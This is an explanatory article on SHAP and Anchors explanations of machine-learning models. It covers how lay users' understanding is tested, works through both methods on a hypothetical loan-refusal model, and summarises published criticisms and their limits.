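# Do short SHAP and Anchors explanations help lay users understand a model's decisions?

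## What is being explained, to whom, and how is understanding tested?

SHAP and Anchors are methods for explaining why a machine-learning model gave a particular output for a particular case. SHAP scores how much each input contributed to the output. Anchors gives an if-then rule that fits the case, and the model gives the same output for almost every case that fits the rule. Designers often cut both down to a few items before showing them to the public, assuming that shorter explanations are easier to understand. Testing that assumption requires deciding what counts as understanding, and experimenters have used the word to mean several different things.

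### Models, features and explanations after the fact

A model is a program that turns a description of a case into an output. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the model's rules by adjusting it until its outputs fit a large set of past cases. Each input the model uses, such as a person's income or age, is called a feature. The output is called a prediction, even when it serves as a decision, as when a bank rejects every applicant whose predicted risk of default is above some limit.

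Many models in commercial use are too long for a person to read. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2024), a survey of 118 firms, found that gradient boosting was the most common type of model, with 32% of reported uses. Gradient boosting adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, often hundreds, and each new tree corrects the errors of the ones before it. A person can easily read one of these trees, but not the sum of several hundred. Delaunay (2024), in *Explainability for Machine Learning Models*, points out that even a decision tree or a linear formula, the textbook examples of a transparent model, becomes hard to follow once it has enough branches or coefficients.

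The usual remedy is to leave the model unchanged and explain its output afterwards ("post hoc"). A second program probes the model and produces a simplified account of what drove the output. In the same survey, 81% of the firms already using AI had some explanation method, and 64% used SHAP. Such an account is an approximation, and Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that the person who receives it cannot check how good the approximation is.

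Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all cases, while a local explanation gives the reasons for one output. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, use a rejected loan application as an example of when a local explanation is needed, and suggest that global explanations suit someone who is looking for bias or doing science. A feature that matters a lot overall may matter little for one applicant, or vice versa. SHAP scores and anchors are local, so someone can fully understand one and still know little about the model's decisions about other people.

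Several of the experiments with lay readers used LIME, a slightly older method whose output, like SHAP's, is a list of features with a score for each. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin designed it to work on any model (*Why Should I Trust You?*, 2016). LIME makes many altered copies of the case by randomly dropping some of its parts, such as words from a text. It runs the model on each copy and gives more weight to copies closer to the original. It then fits a simple additive formula to the results, choosing the feature weights $w$ that minimize $\sum_z \pi(z)\,(f(z) - w\cdot z')^2$. Here $f(z)$ is the model's output for a copy, $z'$ records which parts the copy kept, and $\pi(z)$ is its closeness to the original. The feature weights are the explanation, so if a model diagnoses a patient with flu, sneezing and headache might get positive weights and the absence of fatigue a negative one. LIME itself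 keeps the list short by limiting it to $K$ features. Ribeiro and colleagues thought $K$ could be as large as the user can handle, but they used a constant and left the question to later work. If the model is strongly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no additive formula that fits it well. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) demonstrates that the random copies also introduce uncertainty.

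### A refused loan

A hypothetical lender's model uses three yes-or-no features: a missed payment, high debt, and a short time in the current job. The model refuses a loan if the applicant has a missed payment and at least one of the other two features. Each feature is present in half of all applicants, independently of the other two. One applicant has all three, so the model refuses her.

Nobody needs SHAP or Anchors for a model this small, which makes it a convenient test case because anyone can compare an explanation of the refusal with the rule itself.

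### End users and developers

The refused applicant is an end user, someone who uses or is affected by a model's decisions and has no training in machine learning. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl et al., 2025) sorts the audiences for explanations by what they know and what they want. Developers have technical knowledge and want to debug and improve the model. Operators, such as doctors and bankers, know their trade but not the technology. Validators, such as auditors, know something of both and check for fairness and compliance. Patients and customers know little about either, and want to understand a decision, contest it, or find grounds for trusting it.

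Developers and applicants differ in resources at least as much as in knowledge. A developer who sees an odd score can change one input and run the model again, look into the training data, or compare the explanations of a thousand other cases, while the applicant has only one letter. Yet developers were the main early users of the methods. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) found that most of the deployments they studied served engineers debugging their own models. Dhar and colleagues recommend local explanations for customers, but they list SHAP and LIME as a best fit for developers and validators. For customers they prefer counterfactuals, which describe what would have to be different for the output to change. This is a design judgement that experiments with customers could overturn.

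Designers also shorten explanations most readily for end users. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) contrasts the simplicity that end users seek with the formality and accountability that regulators and auditors need. US credit rules also favor short explanations. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires lenders to disclose the principal reasons for a refusal, and adds that more than four reasons are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". It offers no evidence for that number. Lenders need not describe how or why a factor counted, so a notice may list "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. One acceptable way to choose the reasons is to take the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average, which is a crude form of feature attribution.

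### Five ways to test understanding

Researchers have not settled on one measure. Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, who went through 82 user studies, put the lack of consensus down partly to competing definitions of what to evaluate and how. Most tests nevertheless belong to one of a few families. Applied to the loan, they look like this:

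| Measure | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | A second applicant has a missed payment and a short time in the job, but little debt. What will the model decide? | Refuse |
| Effect of a change | The first applicant pays off her debts and nothing else changes. Will the model now approve her? | No |
| Picking out features | Tick the features that the explanation named. | Whatever the explanation listed |
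| Comprehension question | According to the explanation, which feature counted most against her? | Whatever the explanation shows, if it shows this at all |
| Self-report | "I understand how the model decides", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) | None |

The great merit of forward simulation is that the model determines the right answer. As Doshi-Velez and Kim define the task, participants see an explanation and an input and must give the model's output, whether or not that output is correct about the world. However, participants can score well without learning anything from the explanation. The lender in the example approves more applicants than it refuses, so a participant who always answers "approve" will do better than a coin toss. Participants can also use everyday knowledge, since most adults would guess that missed payments hurt a loan application. To credit the explanation,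 researchers therefore need a comparison group that did not see one, or a task on which everyday knowledge is useless. Baer and colleagues took the second approach and asked participants to predict how a simulated classifier would label meaningless curves. Half of the curves belonged to each class, so guessing would score 50%.

Even then, people can predict well without knowing the rule. With fully correct explanations, 23 people in that experiment predicted at least 16 of 20 cases correctly, but only 12 of them could name the pattern the classifier used. Some of the others may have had the right idea but lacked the words for it, since patterns in abstract curves are hard to describe.

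Predicting the effect of a change is closer to what a refused applicant needs. In what Doshi-Velez and Kim call counterfactual simulation, participants must find a change that would lead to the desired output, which is a more open task than the one in the table. The applicant would get the loan if she had not missed the payment, or if she had both low debt and a long time in the job. A reader who treats the three features as separate reasons for refusal, each worth changing on its own, will get this wrong but still do quite well on many forward-simulation questions.

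Picking out features is the easiest test to score. In Delaunay, participants see an explanation and then mark the features they think most influenced the output. Precision is the share of the marked features that the explanation reported as important, and recall is the share of the explanation's important features that the participant marked. (This precision is unrelated to the rule precision of an anchor.) The explanation serves as the answer key, which limits what the score can show. If the explanation lists only the missed payment and the high debt, a participant who marks those two gets full marks but has learned nothing about time in the job. The test also tends to get easier as the list gets shorter, because there is less to take in, which complicates comparisons between explanations of different lengths.

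Comprehension questions can be about the explanation or about the model, and it is often necessary to check the questionnaire to see which. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) divides the usual questions into fact questions, prediction questions, and articulation questions, which participants answer in their own words. It also warns that multiple choice can overstate understanding, since people may guess or recognise an answer they could not have produced. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) separates questions about what an explanation states from questions about what it leaves unspecified. For example, if the applicant's letter lists only "missed payment", it does not settle whether a missed payment alone leads to refusal. A careful reader would decline to answer that question, and a test without such questions cannot distinguish that reader from one who guesses.

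Self-report measures perceived understanding. It is easy to collect, and researchers often take their items from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which Baer and colleagues note has not been psychometrically validated. In their data, the ratings correlated strongly with one another but only weakly with the prediction scores. A high rating is evidence that people feel informed, which has some value for a lender who wants fewer complaints, but it cannot replace a test with right answers.

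### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, and reliance is a behaviour. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review the literature on both and find that the terms are still confused. A loan officer who agrees with the statement "I trust this model" has expressed trust. If she first meant to approve an application, saw the model's refusal and changed her mind, she has relied on the model. Delaunay counts such changes and calls them behavioural trust, but in Raees and Papangelis's terms they are reliance. The label matters because trust and reliance can differ. The officer may distrust the model and follow it anyway because her employer expects it. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) adds that questionnaires are a poor measure of behaviour and that behaviour is a poor measure of attitudes, so a study can easily measure one and report the other.

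More trust or reliance is not in itself an improvement. Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Reliance is appropriate when people can tell correct from incorrect advice and act accordingly. If a model is usually right, getting people to agree with it more often will improve their decisions on average, even if they haven't learned to spot its mistakes. An experiment therefore has to report the cases of wrong advice separately. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish between trusting a single prediction enough to act on it and trusting the model to behave reasonably once it is in use. A single local explanation bears much more directly on the first kind of trust.

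Unlike the officer, the applicant faces a decision that the lender has already made. She can only accept the refusal, contest it, or act on the stated reasons before she applies again. Reliance experiments mostly put lay people in the officer's role. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis analysed, 20 recruited novices, and the standard design has them make a decision with advice from the model. The results of these experiments therefore apply only partly to the applicant.

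### Real tasks, simplified tasks and computed scores

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by how close they come to actual use. In the closest, people do the real task in its real setting. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, set four requirements for such a test: the real task, scored by what the organisation is trying to achieve; real data; the people who normally do the work; and a design that separates the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. These details can affect the result. An earlier fraud-detection study, in which half the sampled transactions were fraudulent, concluded that explanations made analysts more accurate. Amarasinghe and colleagues retested the same three analysts using the actual fraud rate of 15%, weighted errors by the money at stake,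 and found no evidence that the explanations helped.

Simplified tasks test explanations on people, but outside the setting where the explanations would be used. The standard example is forward simulation, in which paid online volunteers predict the model's output. It is affordable and allows tight control, and lay volunteers at least resemble a refused applicant more than a fraud analyst. The main objection, made in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), is that a prediction task forces participants to study the explanation, whereas people with a decision to make may barely look at it. In experiments that used the same simulated assistant for both kinds of task, participants preferred a different type of explanation in each. Success at forward simulation therefore looks more like a minimum requirement, which is how Baer and colleagues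 treat it, because an explanation that does not help people predict the model in the laboratory is unlikely to help them in an office.

The last group of evaluations involves no people. A program computes how faithfully an explanation reflects the model, or counts its items and treats a lower count as simpler. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept such scores only if studies with human participants have already shown that the scores track what people can use. Researchers seldom do that work. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a database search and could confirm a test with people in 128 of them, or 0.7%. The true share is probably much higher, because the search relied on phrases such as "user evaluation" in the title or abstract and left out the very common term "user study". In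 an earlier survey of 300 conference papers, which Suh and colleagues cite, the figure was one in five. In the papers without such a test, Suh and colleagues often found the claim, stated or implied, that an explanation was obviously clear because it was concise.

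## How is a SHAP explanation computed, and what do its numbers mean?

SHAP uses a method from game theory for dividing money that several people earned together. What each person contributes depends on who else is taking part. Lloyd Shapley's 1953 solution adds the people one at a time, credits each with the resulting rise in earnings, and averages each person's credit over every possible order. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, illustrates the method with three men whose joint winnings depend on the best score among them. The first man answers five questions correctly, the second four and the third none, so they win $5. If the first man joins before the second, he brings in $5 and the second adds nothing. If the second joins before the first, he brings in $4 and the first adds $1. Averaged over every order, the first man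 gets $3, the second $2 and the third nothing.

### From players to features

In SHAP the features are the players and the model's output is the money. A group of players becomes a set $S$ of features whose values are known, and its earnings $v(S)$ are the model's average output when the known features keep the applicant's values and the unknown ones take values from a reference set of cases. The SHAP value of feature $i$ is then

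$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all $n$ features, and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The sum runs over every set $S$ without feature $i$, including the empty set. The term in square brackets is the change in the average output when feature $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$. The baseline, $v(\varnothing)$, is the model's average output over the reference set when no feature values are known.

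### The refused loan, worked out

In the loan example, the model refuses applicants who have a missed payment and also have high debt, a short time in the job, or both. Refusal counts as 1 and approval as 0, and the reference set is all applicants. Half of them have a missed payment, and three quarters of those have at least one of the other features, so the baseline is 0.375. The refused applicant has all three features. As more of her features are known, the average output rises as follows.

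| Known features | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.375 |
| Missed payment | 0.75 |
| High debt | 0.5 |
| Short time in job | 0.5 |
| Missed payment and high debt | 1 |
| Missed payment and short time in job | 1 |
| High debt and short time in job | 0.5 |
| All three | 1 |

Three features can come in six orders. In each order, a feature's credit is the difference between two lines of the table above.

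| Order | Missed payment | High debt | Short time in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment, debt, job | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Payment, job, debt | 0.375 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Debt, payment, job | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Debt, job, payment | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Job, payment, debt | 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Job, debt, payment | 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 |
| **Average (SHAP value)** | **0.458** | **0.083** | **0.083** |

Apart from rounding, the three scores add up to 0.625, the difference between the baseline of 0.375 and the model's output of 1, which means refusal. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and it holds for every case and every model.

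Lundberg and Lee name two more properties. Missingness means that any feature absent from the case gets a score of zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever else is known, its score must not fall. Their theorem is that only the Shapley values have all three properties. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) shows with a counterexample that the theorem also requires a fourth property, symmetry. Crediting features in one fixed order satisfies the first three properties as well. In the first row of the table, the credits assigned this way add up to 0.625, but debt gets 0.25 and time in the job gets nothing, although the model treats the two alike. Symmetry rules this out by requiring equal scores for features that contribute equally to every set. Van Batenburg also found that the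 weights printed in the original theorem are wrong, so the resulting scores may not add up. The formula given here has the correct weights.

### Computing the scores for a real model

Three features have eight subsets, and each additional feature doubles the number, so twenty features have about a million. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) explained a mortality model with 79 features, which have about $6\times10^{23}$ subsets. Each subset also needs its own average over reference cases. Computing the formula directly is therefore infeasible for most models in commercial use, and the software uses two shortcuts.

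KernelSHAP works on any model. It draws a sample of subsets, estimates the average output for each by filling in the unknown features from reference cases, and fits an additive formula to the results. LIME does much the same, but its designers chose the weights in the fit by judgement. Lundberg and Lee derived the weights that make the fitted coefficients equal the Shapley values. A subset with $s$ of the $n$ features gets the weight

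$$\pi(s)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}$$

The weight is infinite when no features or all features are known, so the fitted formula must match the baseline and the actual output. Among the other subsets, the weight is largest for those with very few or nearly all of the features. In the loan example, the six remaining subsets all have a weight of one third, and the regression returns exactly 0.458, 0.083 and 0.083. With dozens of features, KernelSHAP evaluates only a small sample of the subsets, so its scores are estimates and can differ slightly between runs.

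TreeSHAP computes SHAP scores for decision trees and sums of trees, including gradient boosting. As *Fast TreeSHAP* (2021) explains, the underlying calculation follows the case down the tree. Where a split uses a known feature, the program takes the branch that fits the case. Where the feature is unknown, it takes both branches and averages the results, weighted by the share of training cases that went each way. Repeating this for every subset of known features would take exponential time. The algorithm in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) instead goes down each tree once, tracking the proportion of subsets of each size that would reach each leaf. The running time then grows with the square of the tree's depth instead of with $2^n$ for $n$ features. For trees six levels deep and 20 features, that replaces a factor of about a million with one of 36.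 Each feature's score for the whole collection of trees is the sum of its scores for the individual trees, and it has no sampling error.

### What it means not to know a feature

SHAP can average over unknown features in two ways. The interventional, or marginal, version copies their values from randomly chosen reference cases, regardless of the known features. The conditional version copies them only from cases that resemble the applicant in the known features. The two versions give the same result when features are independent, as they are in the loan example.

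Suppose the lender's records also show whether an applicant ever received a payment reminder. Everyone with a missed payment received one and nobody else did. The model does not use this field.

| Feature | Filled in independently | Filled in conditionally |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 0.458 | 0.219 |
| Payment reminder | 0 | 0.219 |
| High debt | 0.083 | 0.094 |
| Short time in job | 0.083 | 0.094 |

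In the right-hand column, the reminder is as informative as the missed payment, so the score is split between them. An applicant who saw these scores would reasonably but wrongly conclude that the lender had counted the reminder against her. Someone auditing the lender for discrimination might still prefer these scores, because they show that a seemingly harmless feature is a proxy for another.

The independent version avoids crediting features that the model ignores, but it requires running the model on cases that could not exist, such as an applicant with a missed payment and no reminder. Such cases were not in the training data, so the model's outputs for them may be arbitrary. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe an attack that exploits this with a model that discriminates on real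 cases but behaves fairly on the artificial ones, so that the KernelSHAP explanations don't reveal the discrimination. They call the choice between the two versions a catch-22.

Specialists still disagree about which version to use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the independent version for almost all uses, while Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional one for managing risk. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP conditionally, although KernelSHAP approximates the definition by treating features as independent. According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), they later came to favour the independent version, and the most common software uses it. TreeSHAP as published in 2019 defaulted to the averages along the tree's branches, which Kumar and colleagues class as conditional, though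 it gives a score of zero to any feature that no tree uses. The label "SHAP value" thus covers several quantities, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* sensibly recommends that anyone who presents such scores name the one they computed.

### Reading a waterfall or force plot

The standard software draws the scores in two main ways. In a waterfall plot the horizontal axis is the model's output. The plot starts at the baseline at the bottom and has one bar for each feature, with the largest at the top. Red bars go to the right and raise the output, and blue bars go to the left and lower it. The last bar ends at the output for the case. For the refused applicant, the plot starts at 0.375, moves to 0.458 with time in the job and to 0.542 with debt, and then makes one long step to 1 with the missed payment. (If the designer has cut the list to a few features, the bars reach the output only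 if one bar stands for all the rest.)

A force plot puts the same bars on a single line. Red segments extend from the left and blue segments from the right, and they meet at the model's output. The refused applicant's plot has no blue segments. The model also refuses an applicant with a missed payment, a short time in the job and low debt, but his plot has one blue segment, for debt. His scores are 0.417 for the missed payment, 0.292 for time in the job and −0.083 for debt.

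The colors show only direction along the output scale. Red means "towards refusal" here because refusal is coded as 1, and if a lender coded approval as 1, the colors would be reversed. The units also vary between models. Many gradient-boosting classifiers add up their trees on a log-odds scale, where a score of 0.5 does not mean 50 percentage points.

Only the two ends of the waterfall plot are outputs of the model or averages of its outputs. The running totals between them are not predictions, because each bar is an average over the six possible orders of adding the features. For example, the total after the bars for time in the job and debt is 0.542, but the model refuses exactly half of the applicants who have both features.

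### Compared with whom?

A SHAP value is a share of the difference between this output and the baseline, so the choice of baseline can change the whole explanation. If the lender compares the applicant only with other people who missed a payment, the baseline rises to 0.75. The missed payment then scores 0, and debt and time in the job score 0.125 each. Both explanations are correct. The original explains why the model refused her when it approves most applicants, and the new one explains why it refused her when it approves some people with the same payment record.

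Kumar and colleagues connect this with research on everyday explanation, in which people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. The average output is an odd point of comparison, because no applicant receives a decision of 0.375, and a refused applicant presumably wants to know why she was refused rather than approved.

### Causes, and changes that would help

SHAP scores describe the model and are not evidence about causes in the world. Missed payments can have a high score even if they have no effect of their own on later default. The word "interventional" can be confusing here because the intervention is on the numbers fed to the model. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) lists the causal reading among the common misinterpretations.

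The scores do not show what would change the model's decision. High debt has a positive score, so it seems to count against the applicant, but paying off her debts alone would not get her the loan. Changing both her debt and her time in the job would be enough, although their scores add up to only 0.167. Removing the missed payment would lower the output by 1, more than twice its score.

The gap is wider in one of Lundberg and Lee's examples. A sickness score is 5 for a patient with either a fever or a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. For a patient with both, SHAP gives each symptom +1, measured from a patient with neither. Yet curing the cough would raise the score from 2 to 5. Lundberg and Lee asked 30 people to divide the credit between the symptoms, and 52 people to divide the winnings of the three men. The most common answers agreed with SHAP much better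 than with the rival methods, which included LIME. But these participants knew the rule, while the reader of an explanation has to work it out from the credit, and "+1, +1" is not enough information to work out the sickness rule.

The scores behave as a reader would expect if the model is additive, meaning that its output is a sum of terms, one for each feature. In a linear model with independent features, the score of feature $i$ is $w_i(x_i-E[x_i])$, its weight times its distance from the average. In other models, a feature's score also depends on the other features. A short time in the job scored 0.083 for the applicant with high debt and 0.292 for the one without. Günther and colleagues show how this can mislead even a careful user. In their model of heart disease, the SHAP values for age rise with age among patients similar to one particular patient. But when they raised only that patient's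 age, the predicted risk fell.

The ranking can also depend on randomness in training. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that retraining a model with a different random seed changed the most important feature in 68% of 77 public datasets. It attributes this to correlation between features, since a model can rely on either of two features that carry nearly the same information.

### The case against Shapley values, and the replies

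Kumar and colleagues made the best-known general criticism. They argue that Shapley's properties are attractive for dividing money but not necessarily what an explanation needs. They single out additivity, the requirement that the scores for the sum of two games equal the sum of their separate scores, which textbook authors have called "mathematically convenient". If a model multiplies three independent features that each average zero, a case with the values 1, 1 and 10 has an output of 10, and every feature scores 3.33. The scores would be equal whatever the three values were, which Kumar and colleagues consider uninformative. Lundberg and colleagues see equal credit as a strength in a closely related case, where a model requires several conditions at once. They hold that no condition should get more credit than another, and they criticise an older method for favouring those tested near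 the bottom of a tree. The two groups disagree about what a score is for, since equal shares divide the credit fairly but do not help someone who wants to know which feature to change.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) makes a second, logical criticism of SHAP by proving that features with no bearing on a particular decision can outrank the ones that determine it. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two features that are each 0 or 1. If the first is 1, the output is 1. If the first is 0, the output is 1.5 when the second is 1 and −0.5 when the second is 0. When both are 1, the output can change only if the first feature changes, yet SHAP gives the first feature 0 and the second 0.25. The first feature gets 0 because its two contributions cancel. Learning it on its own raises the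 average output from 0.75 to 1, and learning it after the second lowers the average from 1.25 to 1.

One defense of SHAP is that it was never meant to find the features that settle a decision. This defense seems mathematically right. The second feature affects the model whenever the first is 0, and 0.25 correctly measures how far knowing it moves the average output. The example also breaks none of the four properties. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) still rejects the defense, arguing that no reasonable meaning of the scores could keep such results from misleading people. The scores don't match the ordinary sense of "important", which is the only sense a lay reader has to go on.

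The critics would keep Shapley's formula but change the definition of $v(S)$. Létoffé and colleagues favor setting $v(S)$ to 1 if the known features are enough to guarantee the output and 0 otherwise. For the refused applicant, this gives 0.667 for the missed payment and 0.167 for each of the other features, the same ranking as before. On real data the rankings often differ. Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features under the two definitions, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same ranking). Average agreement ranged from 0.84 on a small dataset about flowers to almost zero on images of handwritten digits. The two definitions therefore measure different things, but these figures don't show which would serve a reader better.

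Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for moderately rich classes of models, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves, including what someone should change to get a different result. The methods won't necessarily fail this way in every case, and simple models may be exempt. They recommend first deciding what the user wants to know, then testing that directly on the model. For example, the lender could rerun its model with the applicant's debt set to low.

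Günther and colleagues accept much of the criticism but would keep SHAP and print its limits next to the scores. Their "explanation card" for a doctor shows how the scores vary among the 50 most similar patients and how far the prediction could move if one feature changed. If that range is too wide, the doctor can see that the scores can't be relied on to explain the model's behavior. The card needs a plot and a written interpretation for each feature, so it is much longer than the list of scores alone.

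## How is an Anchors rule computed, and what does it promise?

SHAP scores describe one case and do not show which other cases they apply to. LIME has the same weakness, and its designers developed Anchors in response. If a model rates "This movie is not bad" as a positive review, LIME may give the word "not" a positive weight. A reader might then expect "not" to count in favor of the next review too, but in "not good" it counts against the review. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) replaces the weights with a condition: if a review contains both "not" and "bad", the model will almost always call it positive. If either word is missing, the reader can tell that the rule doesn't apply.

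### Precision and coverage

An anchor is a list of conditions, joined by "and", that the explained case satisfies. Its rule precision is the probability that the model gives the same output when those conditions hold and everything else varies. For a model $f$, a case $x$ and a rule $A$,

$$\text{prec}(A)=P_{z\sim D(\cdot|A)}\bigl[f(z)=f(x)\bigr]$$

Here $z$ is an altered copy of the case that still satisfies the rule, and $D(\cdot|A)$ is the distribution from which the program draws such copies. Coverage, $\text{cov}(A)$, is the share of cases that satisfy the rule when the program draws them from $D$ without requiring them to.

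The designer chooses a precision threshold $\tau$, usually 0.95. The program can only estimate a rule's precision from a sample, because an exact figure would require running the model on every possible copy. A second setting, $\delta$, therefore limits the risk that the estimate is wrong. Among the rules that pass, the best is the one with the widest coverage:

$$\max_A\ \text{cov}(A)\quad\text{subject to}\quad P\bigl(\text{prec}(A)\ge\tau\bigr)\ge 1-\delta$$

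Ribeiro and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.05, so the threshold and the confidence level are both 95%. The threshold allows a rule to fail for one in 20 of the cases it covers, and the confidence level allows a 5% risk that it fails more often.

An earlier version of the method, described by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Nothing Else Matters*, looked for the shortest rule that met the threshold rather than the one with the widest coverage. It used length as a stand-in for the reader's effort. Short rules also tend to have wide coverage, since every added condition excludes someone. But the two goals can conflict, because a single condition that fits 2% of people is shorter than a pair of conditions that fits 30%. The standard software for text still minimizes length. According to Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers*, this is because coverage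 takes a lot of computation and requires a collection of texts that may not be available.

### The search

A case has one possible rule for each subset of its features, usually far too many to test, so the program builds rules one condition at a time. It starts from the empty rule, which applies to everyone. It then makes a candidate rule from each feature of the case, estimates each candidate's precision, and extends the best.

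The program estimates precision using altered copies of the case. For data in tables, each copy keeps the values named in the rule and takes all the others from a single reference case. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues replaced words outside the rule with similar words of the same part of speech. The standard software instead gives each of those words a 50% chance of being replaced by a placeholder that has no meaning for the model.

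Each copy requires one run of the model, and most candidates are not worth many runs. The program treats the choice as a "multi-armed bandit" problem, named after slot machines, in which a gambler tries to find the machine with the best payout using as few coins as possible. Here each candidate rule is a machine, each run of the model is a coin, and the machine pays out if the model's output stays the same. For every candidate, the program keeps an estimate of its precision with an upper and a lower bound. In each round it draws one more copy for the candidate with the highest estimate and one for whichever other candidate has the highest upper bound. It stops when the second candidate's upper bound is no more than a small tolerance (0.1 in the 2018 experiments) above the first's lower bound. As a result, weak candidates get only a few samples, and most samples go to strong candidates with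 similar precision.

The program then draws more copies until the lower bound on the best candidate rule's precision is above the threshold or the upper bound is below it. It needs more copies when the rule's precision is closer to 0.95. In a simple test of a single rule, 59 copies in a row with the same output would be enough for 95% confidence that the precision is above 0.95, because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. If the rule's true precision is 0.96, the test needs thousands of copies.

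A search that keeps only one rule at a time cannot undo a bad early choice. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore used a beam search, which keeps the ten most precise candidates in each round and extends them all. When a rule passes the threshold, the program records it and then keeps only candidates with wider coverage. Adding conditions never widens coverage, so the candidates soon run out, and the program returns the recorded rule with the widest coverage.

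### The refused loan as a rule

These are all the rules that fit the refused applicant, who has all three features:

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.375 | 1 |
| Missed payment | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| High debt | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Short time in job | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Missed payment and high debt | 1 | 0.25 |
| Missed payment and short time in job | 1 | 0.25 |
| High debt and short time in job | 0.5 | 0.25 |
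| All three | 1 | 0.125 |

At a threshold of 0.95, no single condition is precise enough. Two of the pairs have a precision of 1 and the same coverage, and the rule with all three conditions is narrower, so the search stops at pairs. The applicant sees either "missed payment and high debt" or "missed payment and short time in job". Lopardo and colleagues note that when several rules qualify, the software picks one at random, so two applicants with identical records could receive different explanations.

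Both rules are completely accurate, but neither describes the lender's whole policy. The model refuses 37.5% of applicants and each rule covers 25%, so a third of all refusals fall outside the rule she sees. An anchor is a sufficient condition for the output, but not a necessary one. If she paid off her debts, the model would still refuse her because she would still satisfy the other rule.

The threshold matters as much as the model. At 0.7, the search would return "missed payment" alone, which covers half of all applicants and is wrong about a quarter of them. (Deleting the second condition from the finished rule would have the same effect.)

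The precision column is identical to the column of average outputs used to compute the applicant's SHAP values. Because refusal counts as 1 and approval as 0, the average output for a set of known features is the share of matching cases that the model refuses, which is the precision of a rule for refusal. (For an approved applicant, the precision is 1 minus the average.) SHAP uses these numbers to give debt and time in the job equal scores, while Anchors looks for one set of features with high enough precision and leaves out one of those two.

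### Long rules and narrow rules

The length of an anchor depends on the case. An applicant without a missed payment gets a rule with one condition, "no missed payment", which guarantees approval and covers half of all applicants. Cases close to the model's dividing line need many more conditions, since almost any change would alter the output. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, the model gave a man a 57% chance of earning over $50,000 a year. His anchor had nine conditions, covering his country, capital losses, race, family role, marital status, age, sex, education and occupation. A reader can learn little from this anchor except that the prediction was close, and they suggest that a LIME explanation may be more useful in such cases. This is a serious drawback for loan applicants, because those who only just missed approval have the most to gain from knowing what tipped the decision.

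Coverage can be low even for ordinary cases. Ribeiro and colleagues computed anchors for three models on each of three datasets and tested them on new cases. Average precision was between 93.4% and 99.7%, close to the target or above it. For the gradient-boosting models, rules covered an average of 28.4% of cases in the loan data, 9.7% in the income data and 4.8% in data on released prisoners. For a neural network trained on the prisoner data, average coverage was 1.1%. Someone who wants to understand the model can look at several rules, and ten well-chosen ones covered about half of the prisoner data, but a refused applicant normally receives only one rule.

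Two anchors with opposite outputs can also apply to the same person, because each allows exceptions. Ribeiro and colleagues consider this unlikely and suggest investigating any such case and perhaps raising the threshold.

### Where the ranges come from

One anchor in the loan data predicts a bad loan for any credit score up to 649. Another predicts a good loan for a score between 649 and 699 and an amount between $5,400 and $10,000. Anchors divides numerical features into ranges before it searches for rules, so these limits may not match any cut-off in the model. The Alan Turing Institute lists such arbitrary thresholds among the method's limitations, along with the possibility that no suitable rule exists.

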